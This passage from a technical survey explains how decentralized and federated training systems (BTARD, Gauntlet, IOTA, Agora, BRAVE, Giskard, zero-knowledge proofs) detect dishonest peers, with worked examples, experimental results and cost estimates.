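A validator that finds a mismatch accuses the peer it checked. All the other peers then recompute the gradient. If the result doesn't match the hashes, they ban the accused; otherwise, they ban the accuser. Gorbunov and colleagues cite the Code of Hammurabi as the precedent for this rule.

BTARD therefore removes a peer that bad-mouths another. Under PoCQ, a false cosine could stand unless the rejected worker challenged it, because the other peers didn't have the updates. In BTARD, every peer has the data needed to settle the dispute. An accusation takes a lot of computation because the whole network has to recompute a gradient, but each one removes at least one dishonest peer, so seven attackers can cause at most seven accusations.

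A dishonest validator can also approve an accomplice's false gradient, and BTARD has no penalty for this. It relies on the random draw, which will eventually assign an honest validator to the accomplice.

Some offences are visible only to the victim. For example, if D sends F a part that doesn't match D's hash, F can't prove it to the others. BTARD lets F expel D without proof, but F has to leave as well. Attackers gain nothing by using this rule against honest peers. If seven of 16 peers are dishonest and one of them uses it to expel an honest peer, both leave and the dishonest share falls from 43.8% to 42.9%.

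### Checking a combination with one number per peer

A peer can compute its own gradient honestly and still combine the parts of other peers' gradients incorrectly. BTARD checks the combination with a random projection, which reduces each peer's part of the check to a single number. A direct check would require every peer to see all the parts, and BTARD divides up the gradients to avoid sending that much data.

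Suppose F combines a part of the gradient that covers two parameters. Three peers send F the values (7, 3), (3, 4) and (2, −1). None of these is extreme enough for clipping to matter, so the correct result is the average, (4, 2). The peers' differences from this result are (3, 1), (−1, 2) and (−2, −3), which add up to zero. When the rule clips some differences, the correct result is the one that makes all the differences add up to zero after clipping.

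After F commits to its result, the joint draw produces a random direction, say (0.6, 0.8). Each peer multiplies its difference by the direction, number by number, adds up the products and broadcasts the total. The first peer broadcasts 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

| F's result | First peer | Second peer | Third peer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2), correct | 2.6 | 1.0 | −3.6 | 0 |
| (4.5, 2), false | 2.3 | 0.7 | −3.9 | −0.9 |

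The sum is not zero, so the second result is false. If F had known the direction in advance, it could have shifted the result by (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the direction, and kept the sum at zero. A direction drawn afterwards has practically no chance of being at right angles to the error.

An accomplice could broadcast a false number to bring the sum back to zero. But the correct number follows from the accomplice's gradient and F's result, and neither can be changed without contradicting its hash. A validator that later recomputes the accomplice's gradient will find the false number, and the peers then ban both the accomplice and F, which covered up the lie.

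With d parameters and n peers, each peer handles O(d + n²) data per step. Combining gradients without any checks takes O(d), and the n² comes from the hashes and test numbers, which don't get longer as the model grows. For a model with 100 million parameters and 64 peers, n² is only 4,096. With 10,000 peers, n² would equal d, so the method suits large models better than very large numbers of peers.

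### How many attacks come before a check

In each step, a validator has a 1/n chance of drawing a particular attacker. If δ is the dishonest share of the peers, the validator has a probability of 1 − δ of being honest. With m validators, the chance that an honest one checks this attacker is therefore about m(1 − δ)/n. The average number of attacks up to and including the one that gets caught is the inverse of this:

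n / (m(1 − δ))

With 16 peers, seven of them dishonest, and one check per step, this is 16 / (9/16), or about 28. The paper's proofs instead use n/m, which gives 16 because it leaves out the chance that the validator is dishonest.

| Peers | Dishonest | Checks per step | Average attacks per attacker | Share of peers busy checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 1 | 28 | 6% |
| 16 | 7 | 2 | 14 | 13% |
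| 64 | 31 | 4 | 31 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 1 | 1,667 | 0.1% |

The number of checks has to grow with the network, or each attacker will last longer. If all seven attackers in the first row attack in every step, checks remove the last one after about 40 steps on average. An attacker that attacks only in every tenth step lasts ten times as long but still makes only 28 attacks on average.

This limit on the number of attacks is the main advantage over robust aggregation alone, which lets attackers push the model in the same direction in every round. Because the attacks eventually stop, Gorbunov and colleagues can prove that training reaches any desired accuracy. If the target is precise enough, training takes about as many steps as it would without attackers. The proofs assume that at most about a tenth of the peers are dishonest, so the evidence for larger shares is experimental.

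### The experiments with BTARD

In the main experiment, 16 peers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Without attackers, the classifier reached 93.5% accuracy. In the runs with attackers, seven of the peers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step until the others banned them, which usually took fewer than 150 steps.

The attackers reversed their gradients, trained on wrong labels or re-sent gradients from 1,000 steps earlier, among other methods. They also used "A Little Is Enough", the attack that PoCQ never detected. With the stronger of two clipping limits, the model needed only one check per step to recover from every attack except "A Little Is Enough", which required two. Recomputation exposes the attackers' gradients even when they look normal, because they don't match what honest training would have produced. Robust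 rules such as the median failed against most of the attacks, even when a trusted server applied them.

The researchers also trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on 16 machines with seven attackers and one check per step. The attacks temporarily raised the model's error, but the model recovered much faster than retraining from scratch would have allowed. With 64 machines, 31 attackers and four checks per step, the peers banned all the attackers within 100 to 150 steps. This larger test covered only two kinds of attack, with one run each.

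Without attackers, final accuracy on the photographs was 0.6% lower with the stronger clipping and 0.1% higher with the weaker. Combining gradients by the clipping rule added less than 4% to the time for a step, even during an attack. The larger overhead came from peers that checked others' work instead of training, which took up an eighth of the total computing power with two checks per step.

Dishonest validators in the image tests never accused anyone, so these tests did not cover false accusations. The accusation rule relies on everyone being able to recompute the disputed gradient and get the same answer. This is hard to arrange because different graphics processors can round the same calculation slightly differently, and even a tiny difference changes the hash. The machines in the first ALBERT experiment all had the same type of processor, but in a mixed network, an honest peer could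 fail the comparison.

### Making new accounts work first

A banned attacker can return under a new name, so Gorbunov and colleagues suggest a probation period. A newcomer computes gradients that the others check but don't use, and it joins fully only after validators have approved T of these gradients. A newcomer that skips or falsifies a gradient risks a ban.

This means an attacker does worse by splitting one computer's work across several accounts. Suppose T is 10 and an attacker with two accounts computes honestly for only one at a time, chosen by coin toss. Each account has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten checks, so the attacker can expect about 0.002 accepted accounts. If it computed for only one account, it could expect that account to be accepted.

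With 16 peers, seven of them dishonest, and one check per step, a newcomer needs about 280 steps to collect ten approvals from honest validators. An attacker would therefore need real computing power for each account, whereas TPFed's ledger fees would cost the attacker a fraction of a cent. A banned attacker could still return each time by working honestly for another 280 steps, and one with half of the network's computing power could take over. Gorbunov and colleagues call the method a heuristic and don't prove that training succeeds under Sybil attacks.

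### Why hospitals can't use it

These checks depend on data that every peer can read. If hospital H published a hash of its gradient, no other hospital could recompute the gradient without H's patient records. E could still claim 20,000 records and invent a gradient to match, and nobody could show that its hash came from an invented gradient.

To recompute a peer's work, a validator also needs the parameters that peer started from. A BTARD validator already has them because all peers share one model. In TPFed, each peer has its own model, so a validator would need a copy of that model as well as the data.

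### Gauntlet: measuring what an update is worth

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet and the first model trained with it, which has 1.2 billion parameters. Bittensor paid peers for their updates. Anyone could register without approval or proof of identity, and peers could train however they liked. For example, a peer with a fast computer could process more text than the standard software required. A validator that only repeated the standard calculation would get a different result and reject this update, even though the peer had done better than expected.

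Gauntlet's validators therefore test the update itself. They measure the shared model's loss, its average error, on a sample of text. They then apply a scaled-down version of the peer's update and measure the loss again. The peer's loss score is the improvement:

loss score = (loss before the update) − (loss after the update)

Computing a loss score also takes much less computation than repeating a peer's work, because it needs only small batches of text and no training. In the later Covenant-72B run, a peer's standard workload for one round was about 11.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which took eight powerful processors 20 minutes.

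### Did the peer do its own work?

A copied update improves the model as much as the original, so the loss score doesn't distinguish them. Copying is easy because peers upload their updates to online storage that every peer can read. A peer can download a good update and upload it as its own before the round closes.

Gauntlet assigns each peer its own portion of the training text each round. Training usually improves a model most on the examples it was trained on, so the validator compares how much a peer's update improves the model on that peer's assigned text and on randomly chosen text. Suppose A trains on its assigned text, E copies A's update, and D reverses its own update before sending it.

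| Peer | Improvement on its assigned text | Improvement on random text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 0.0060 | 0.0040 | +1 |
| E, copied from A | 0.0039 | 0.0041 | −1 |
| D, reversed | −0.0060 | −0.0040 | −1 |

A never trained on E's text, so neither sample was used to train the update E copied. E could as easily have scored +1, so one result proves little. The validator keeps a running average of each peer's results. If each new result counts for 10% and honest peers get +1 in 80% of tests, their averages settle around 0.6. A copier's average usually stays within about 0.2 of 0.

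Commit-reveal would stop E from copying A's update in the same round, but it wouldn't stop one owner from submitting the same work under several names. The assigned text helps prevent both. A peer might still get around it by copying a good update and then training briefly on its own assigned text, which could produce a positive average with much less work. The simulations that Lidin and colleagues report don't include such a peer.

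### Ranking peers over many rounds

Loss scores vary so much between rounds that the same peer can get very different results for the same work. Validators in the first run could also test only five peers per round. But the researchers found that how peers ranked within a round was a fairly reliable guide to quality, so Gauntlet uses only that ranking. It feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games, which raises a player's rating when it beats others and lowers it when it loses. Ratings carry over from round to round, so Gauntlet can compare peers that were never tested together.

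A peer's overall score is its rating multiplied by its running average from the assigned-text test. A peer that copies updates and has an average near 0 therefore earns little, however good those updates are.

A peer's pay is proportional to the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score in the network. One account 10 points above the lowest score would earn ten times as much as ten accounts 1 point above it combined. This gives participants a reason to put all their hardware behind one strong account instead of many weak ones.

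The researchers simulated a standard peer, one that processed twice as much text, and one that fell three rounds behind. The ratings soon separated all three, but none was trying to cheat.

### Quick checks on everyone else

Validators also run cheaper checks on a larger group, which always includes the peers whose updates currently go into the model:

- The peer must upload its update during a short window at the end of the round.
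- The update must have the right format.
- The peer must send a few parameters from its copy of the model. The validator compares them with its own to estimate how many steps the peer's copy has drifted, and the limit is three.

Each failure multiplies the peer's running average by 0.75, so five in a row cut it to less than a quarter. These checks are good at finding broken or outdated peers, but a free-rider can pass them by downloading the current model and uploading something in the right format on time.

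Gauntlet averages the updates of the 15 highest-scoring peers with equal weight. It first scales the updates to the same length so that one oversized update can't dominate the average. In Covenant-72B, it scales them relative to their median length.

Scaling doesn't help against an update of normal size that points the wrong way. With only five loss tests per round, at least ten of the 15 updates went into the model because of their senders' earlier results. If 50 peers took part and validators chose five at random, a trusted peer that began sending harmful updates would, on average, first be tested on its tenth. It would then lose part of its rating but not be banned. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may go undetected and that a bad update can get in before the system lowers its sender's score.

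### What the two runs produced

The first run lasted 20,000 rounds and produced a model that did about as well as one the researchers trained conventionally for the same number of steps. Both models scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the peers' model scored 71.4% and the conventional one 71.9%. The peers' model's error fell faster in the first half of the run, probably because some peers processed extra text to earn more. The researchers estimate that the peers used between 100 and 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model, so the two models may have trained on different amounts of text.

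*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join, but a peer was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which rules out most volunteers. At least 70 accounts contributed over the whole run. The number of participants could be higher, because some accounts may have changed hands, or lower, because some participants may have run several accounts.

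An average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and an average of 16.9 updates went into the model. Validators therefore left out about 31% of submissions, but this figure doesn't measure cheating. They left some out because Gauntlet accepted at most 20 updates per round and deliberately kept more peers active than it needed, so that it could replace any that dropped out. Other submissions failed a check, were of low quality or looked like copies, but the report doesn't include a count for each reason. There appear to be no published figures on how many peers tried to cheat in either run.

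Each round of Covenant-72B had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the peers' processors were training about 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run over the internet that admitted only approved participants, reached about 82% with a model of 10 billion parameters. The peers in Covenant-72B kept communication short by compressing their updates more than 146-fold. The validators' computing is additional overhead.

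The table compares the model with INTELLECT-1 and with two models of similar size trained in conventional data centres. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Covenant-72B | INTELLECT-1 | LLM360 K2 (65 billion) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, academic and professional knowledge | 67.1 | 32.7 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 56.8 | 44.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
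| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 70.3 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande, resolving ambiguous pronouns | 75.9 | 63.3 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as the two data-centre models, though LLaMA-2-70B was trained on almost twice as much text. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, so all of these models are far behind the best ones of 2026. Open participation didn't ruin the model, but nobody knows whether the run faced a determined attack, so the result doesn't show how well Gauntlet would withstand one.

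### Who checks the validator?

Gauntlet is open to anyone who wants to train, but it depends heavily on its validators. Bittensor's Yuma Consensus limits how far one validator's false scores can change the payments, but it doesn't protect the model in the same way. In the first run, the validator with the most stake published the list of 15 contributors and the saved copies of the model that newcomers started from. Peers had to follow that list to stay synchronized. Lidin and colleagues describe this as a simplification that later versions could remove, but in Covenant-72B a validator still chose the contributors.

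If that validator put D on the list, D's harmful update would go into every peer's model. Other validators could download the update, repeat the loss test and see the problem. But Gauntlet has nothing like BTARD's accusation rule, under which the whole network would settle the dispute and ban whoever was lying. The runs also depended on outside companies, since all updates passed through commercial cloud storage.

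A hospital could use part of Gauntlet more easily than BTARD. It could apply a neighbour's update to its own model and measure the improvement on its own reference data, which is close to how TPFed tests predictions. It couldn't use the assigned-text test, because that requires the validator to have each peer's training data.

### Other ways to check open training

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) returns to checking peers by repeating their work. IOTA also runs on Bittensor, but it splits the model between peers, so each one trains only a few layers and needs less memory. A validator secretly follows a randomly chosen peer and reruns part of its training. It accepts the work if the two results point in nearly the same direction, which allows for small rounding differences that would make their hashes differ. Peers can't improve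 on the standard method, as they can under Gauntlet, because the validator would no longer be able to reproduce their work.

IOTA checks how peers combine their parameters by giving each piece of the job to two peers and comparing their answers. Each peer shares one piece with every other peer working on the same layers, so a peer that cheats alone disagrees with all of them. Two cheats could agree on a false answer for the piece they share. If ten of 50 peers on the same layers are dishonest, they could do this for 45 of the 1,225 pieces, or 3.7%. Quinque and colleagues, who describe their results as preliminary, argue that peers can't coordinate because each sees only its own assignments, but colluders could compare theirs. IOTA also relies on a central coordinator to assign the work and decide when to combine it.

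*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an open run that reached far more people with ordinary hardware. Over 40 days, 330 computers, most with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Computers joined 669 times and left 607 times. The network processed text at 63% of the rate of a data centre with the same total computing power, and the model came close to matching one trained conventionally.

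Agora also splits the model, and no participant ever holds all of it. A peer therefore can't apply another's update to the whole model and measure the loss, as Gauntlet's validators do. Instead, a single component, the Authorizer, verifies each computer's software package before admitting it. Agora therefore relies heavily on the Authorizer and its software check. The check gives less assurance about what a computer does after admission, when its owner may be able to change the software or the results it sends.

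## BRAVE and Giskard: checking models that must stay private

The validators in PoCQ, BTARD and Gauntlet read the updates they judge. Hospitals may not want to allow that, because a model or an update can reveal information about the records used to produce it. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes two such attacks. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. If the model predicts deaths in intensive care, finding that the record was included reveals that the patient was in intensive care. In gradient inversion, the attacker reconstructs the records themselves.

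If peers hide their updates, however, nobody can see which ones are false. Robust rules such as the median and Krum also need to compare updates. BRAVE, from January 2024, and Giskard, from June 2026, try to make these comparisons without showing anyone the models.

### A commitment that allows addition

A hash commitment fixes a number, but nobody can calculate with it. The hashes of 3 and 5 are of no help in checking a claim that the two numbers add up to 8. BRAVE uses Pedersen commitments, which do allow this. To commit to a number w, a peer draws a secret random number r and publishes

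C(w, r) = g^w · h^r

where g and h are public numbers and all multiplication takes place in a finite group, for example by keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. Multiplying two commitments adds the exponents:

C(w₁, r₁) · C(w₂, r₂) = g^(w₁ + w₂) · h^(r₁ + r₂) = C(w₁ + w₂, r₁ + r₂)

The product of two commitments is therefore a commitment to the sum of their messages.

In a small example, g is 2, h is 3, and the peers keep remainders after division by 23. H commits to 3 with r = 4. Since 2³ · 3⁴ = 648, which leaves a remainder of 4, H publishes 4. A commits to 5 with r = 2 and publishes 12. The product of the published values is 48, which leaves a remainder of 2. A commitment to 8 with r = 6 is 2⁸ · 3⁶ = 186,624, which also leaves 2. If H and A reveal only the sums, 8 and 6, anyone can confirm that 8 is the correct total without learning either peer's number.

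The commitment is perfectly hiding, because every message gives the same published value for some r. For instance, H's published value of 4 is also a commitment to 5 with r = 1. The commitment is binding only if H can't find that second solution. In the toy version H can find it, because 2⁸ leaves a remainder of 3, which means h = g⁸. Anyone who knows this exponent can open a commitment to any number. In a group of realistic size, no known method can find the exponent in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

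### How BRAVE compares hidden models

*Brave* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol in which N peers train one shared model and at most f of them are dishonest. Suppose there are six peers and the model has a single parameter, which BRAVE converts to a whole number. Among the five honest peers, H has 12, A has 10, F has 6, G has 16 and J has 11. The dishonest peer, D, has made up the value 90.

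1. **Commitment.** Each peer trains and then broadcasts a Pedersen commitment to every parameter. The broadcast method ensures that all honest peers receive the same commitments.
2. **Comparison.** Each pair of peers disguises its values with random masks so that the others can compare them.
3. **Sorting and trimming.** The peers sort the values of each parameter and drop the f lowest and the f highest.
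4. **Aggregation.** The peers whose values remain send them under new masks, which cancel when everyone adds them up. The product of these peers' original commitments must match the total. If it doesn't, the others can find out who sent a false value.

In the second stage, suppose A draws the mask 31 and F draws 45. A sends F its masked value, 41, and a commitment to the mask. F multiplies that commitment by A's original one and checks that the product is a commitment to 41. F sends A its own masked value, 51, and A checks it in the same way. Each then adds its own mask to the value it received and sends the total to the other four peers. Those peers get 86 from F, which is A's value plus both masks, and 82 from A, which is F's value plus both masks. Both totals include the same masks, so A's value must be larger.

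The peers broadcast these results and accept an ordering once more than 2f of them report it. For any two honest peers, the other N − 2 make the comparison, and up to f of those may lie or stay silent. The remaining N − 2 − f must be more than 2f, so BRAVE requires N > 3f + 2. Among ten peers, it can therefore tolerate at most two dishonest ones.

In the example, the peers drop F's 6 and D's 90. The other four values add up to 49, so the new parameter is 12.25. The honest peers' average is 11, and a plain average of all six values would be about 24.

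### What the commitments prove

BRAVE's checks prove that a peer used the same model throughout the round. D can't commit to 90, claim 5 in the comparisons and add 200 to the total. Like hash commitments, the checks don't show that the peer trained its model honestly. Only the trimming removes D's invented 90, and it would keep a less extreme value such as 15. E could commit to the previous round's shared model without training, and that model's values would probably fall near the middle.

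### How much BRAVE hides

Xu and colleagues prove that peers which don't collude can't learn another peer's model from the messages it sends. Colluding peers can easily get around this protection. F withholds the 86 from A because A could subtract its own value and mask from it to find F's mask, and then F's value. But any of the other four peers could pass the 86 to A.

The published protocol also leaks the models to a single curious peer that combines messages from several others. H receives both 86 and 82, and the difference between them is exactly the difference between A's and F's values, 4. In the same way, H learns that J's value is 1 more than A's and that G's is 6 more. The final total for H, A, J and G is 49, and H knows that its own share is 12. The other three values therefore add up to 37:

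A + (A + 1) + (A + 6) = 37

So A's value is 10, and H can use the differences to calculate everyone else's. H can do this for every parameter in every round without breaking a rule. The theorem doesn't rule this out because BRAVE's definition of privacy covers only the messages that a peer itself sends. To prevent this, the peers would need a comparison that reveals which value is larger but not by how much.

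### BRAVE's experiments and cost

Xu and colleagues tested BRAVE with ten peers, two of them dishonest, on handwritten digits and small photographs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Attack | Digits, plain average | Digits, BRAVE | Photographs, plain average | Photographs, BRAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 97.2 | 63.9 | 63.6 |
| Training on wrong labels | 89.9 | 96.7 | 52.2 | 60.9 |
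| Reversed signs | 11.4 | 97.0 | 48.7 | 63.5 |
| Strong random noise | 53.0 | 97.1 | 10.0 | 61.9 |

With four dishonest peers, twice the permitted number, one attack prevented the model from converging. The data were IID and none of the attackers tried to stay within the honest range, which favoured a trimmed mean. Xu and colleagues ran no privacy attack, reasoning that peers never see one another's models.

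They also reported no running times or message sizes, but both can be estimated from the algorithms. In the second stage, every peer sends four numbers per parameter about each of its N − 1 partners to N − 2 others. Counting all the stages, and assuming 32 bytes for each number or commitment, a peer sends about 17 kilobytes per parameter with ten peers and 2 megabytes with 100. For a million-parameter model, that is 17 gigabytes or 2 terabytes per round. With ten peers, each peer must also check 72 commitments per parameter when it compares the others. If each check takes a tenth of a millisecond, one processor core would need two hours for a million parameters.

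### Giskard: finding a median by counting

Giskard computes an approximate median for each parameter without comparing pairs of peers. Every peer answers whether its value is at most some threshold, and Giskard counts the yes answers and halves the range in which the median can lie.

Suppose the peers are H, A, F, G and D, with the same honest values as before, and the range is 0 to 16 after an opening question about 16. D always answers no. The median is the third of the five values, so three yes answers mean the median is no higher than the threshold.

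| Threshold | Yes answers | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 to 16 |
| 12 | 3 | 8 to 12 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 to 12 |
| 11 | 2 | 11 to 12 |

The result is the midpoint, 11.5. If D always answered yes, the result would be 9.5. D can change each count by only one, so it can't move the result outside the range of honest values.

The peers hide their answers by secret sharing. To share a 1 for yes, A picks a random line that starts at 1, such as 1 + 5x, and gives three committee members its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 6, 11 and 16. F shares its own yes with the line 1 + 2x, which gives 3, 5 and 7. Each member adds its two shares. The totals, 9, 16 and 23, lie on the line 2 + 7x, which starts at 2, the number of yes answers. In the real system, the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime, so one share reveals nothing. Larger committees use curves instead of lines, so that a larger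 group of dishonest members still learns nothing.

D could try to share 1,000 instead of 0 or 1. To catch this, the committee calculates b(1 − b) from the shares of each answer b. The result is zero only if b is 0 or 1, and the committee replaces any other answer with 0. This check limits D's influence but doesn't show that its answer is true. Giskard doesn't require D's answers to be consistent with one another, because D can add at most one to each count even if they aren't.

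### Committees, noise and guarantees

Giskard arranges small, randomly chosen committees in a tree, because a single committee would be overloaded by a million peers' answers. Each committee at the bottom adds up its own peers' answers and passes the subtotal upward in newly made shares. The committee at the top adds random noise to the total, reveals the noisy count and sends the next threshold down.

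The noise provides differential privacy, which limits how much the published results can depend on any one peer. Removing a peer's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but needs more noise.

The required noise also grows with the square root of the number of counts that Giskard publishes. For a model with 10,000 parameters, 100 training rounds and ten questions per parameter, the formula that Touat and colleagues use gives a typical error of about 1,800 per count, even at the weak privacy level of ε = 10. That is about 0.2% of the total in a network of a million peers, but in a network of 100 hospitals, where no count can exceed 100, the noise would hide the answers completely.

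Giskard assumes that fewer than a quarter of the peers are dishonest, that the attacker chose them before the protocol started, and that honest messages arrive on time. If fewer than a quarter of the members of every randomly drawn committee are dishonest, the committees reveal only the noisy counts. For an even number of peers n, of which f are dishonest, the result before noise and rounding is within √((n − f)/(n/2 − f)) standard deviations of the honest average. This bound is 1.5 when a tenth of the peers are dishonest and 1.73 when the share reaches a quarter.

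### How well the median trains a model

Touat and colleagues tested the median with 100 peers, 25 of them dishonest, against two attacks designed to be hard to detect. They compared it with CAF, a more sophisticated rule that would require too much computation to run on secret shares. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under the more harmful attack.

| Division of the data | Digits, Giskard's median | Digits, CAF | Photographs, Giskard's median | Photographs, CAF |
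|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even | 97 | 99 | 48 | 70 |
| Uneven | 96 | 99 | 21 | 59 |
| Very uneven | 18 | 97 | 11 | 29 |

The median fails when peers' data differ greatly, which is when hospitals would most need it. The attackers in these tests could read all the honest updates, which Giskard would hide, so real attackers might do less damage.

Another experiment included the noise and had 11,850 peers, 24% of them dishonest. In 11 of 12 settings, Giskard did better than methods in which each peer adds noise to its own update. Noise on individual updates makes honest peers look more different from one another, so attackers can deviate further without standing out. Under one attack, Giskard reached 63% accuracy, compared with 16% for CAF on noisy updates. However, this was at ε = 100, which offers almost no formal privacy. All the accuracy tests simulated the calculation without the cryptography.

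### Which one sends less

| | BRAVE | Giskard |
|---|---|---|
| Every peer computes | Commitment checks for every pair of other peers | One comparison per parameter and question |
| Every peer sends | Commitments and masked values to all other peers | Shares of a yes or no to one committee |
| Committee members also | No committees | Check and add up answers, pass on subtotals, generate noise |
| Other peers learn | The shared model and, by subtraction, every peer's model | Noisy counts and the shared model |

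Touat and colleagues calculated Giskard's traffic by counting the messages in their implementation. Their figures are for the busiest peer when a tenth of the peers are dishonest, and cover ten questions about a single parameter. The BRAVE figures add received data to the estimate above.

| Peers | BRAVE, per parameter | Giskard, per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 0.5 gigabytes | 392 gigabytes |
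| 1,000,000 | About 125 million gigabytes | 1,990 gigabytes |

Giskard's traffic grows so slowly with the number of peers that it sends far less data than BRAVE in very large networks, but BRAVE sends far less in a network of 1,000. Neither is practical for a neural network with this many peers. Giskard's traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so with 1,000 peers and 10,000 parameters, the busiest peer would need about a year to complete one round at a gigabit per second. With a million peers, generating the noise accounts for 89.5% of the busiest peer's traffic, so making this step more efficient would help most. Traffic also depends heavily on the share of dishonest peers. As that share approaches a quarter, committees must be much larger to stay safe, and at 20% the busiest of a million peers would handle about 3 million gigabytes per parameter.

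### What it costs to prove the training itself

Zero-knowledge proofs, which Inference Labs proposed for Bittensor's scores, can also show that a peer really trained its model. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds such a proof for fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. The proof covers the model's predictions, gradients and update without revealing the data or the parameters.

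A powerful graphics processor took 122 seconds to produce the proof for one training step on one example with a 3-billion-parameter model, and another 156 seconds to produce the commitments the proof needs. The commitments took up 136 megabytes, and checking the proof took 1.9 seconds. If H trained for 100 such steps in a round, it would need almost eight hours to produce the proofs and commitments, and every peer that checked them would have to download 13.6 gigabytes. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), producing the proof takes about a thousand times as long as the training step.

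Even this proof would not fully expose E, which claimed 20,000 records but had only 2,000. The proof shows that E trained on the data it committed to, but E could invent the other 18,000 records and train on them correctly.

Proving participation takes far less computation. In *FedPoP* (İşler, van Kempen and colleagues, 2025), participants jointly sign the finished model, and the server gives them all a secret key. A participant can later use both to prove that it took part, without revealing who it is. The proof takes 0.06 seconds, and the system adds about one second to each round. But a free-rider that sent a useless update would receive the same signature and key, and a participant could pass them to an outsider. FedPoP also needs a server and assumes that nobody sends poisoned updates.

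Other systems prove how well a model performs instead of how its owner trained it. *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025) reports proofs of 128 bytes regardless of model size, though proofs for larger models take longer to generate. In *ZK-HybridFL* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026), a decentralized system, each peer proves its model's error on its own private test data, so a dishonest peer could pick examples on which its model performs well.

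*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by making the owner commit to the model before an auditor chooses the test. For language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proving the main operations on a text of 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. The computation required doesn't depend on how long the model was trained. H could use such a proof to test a neighbour on its own reference data without seeing the neighbour's model. But H would learn only the score, and would still need the neighbour's predictions to improve its own model.
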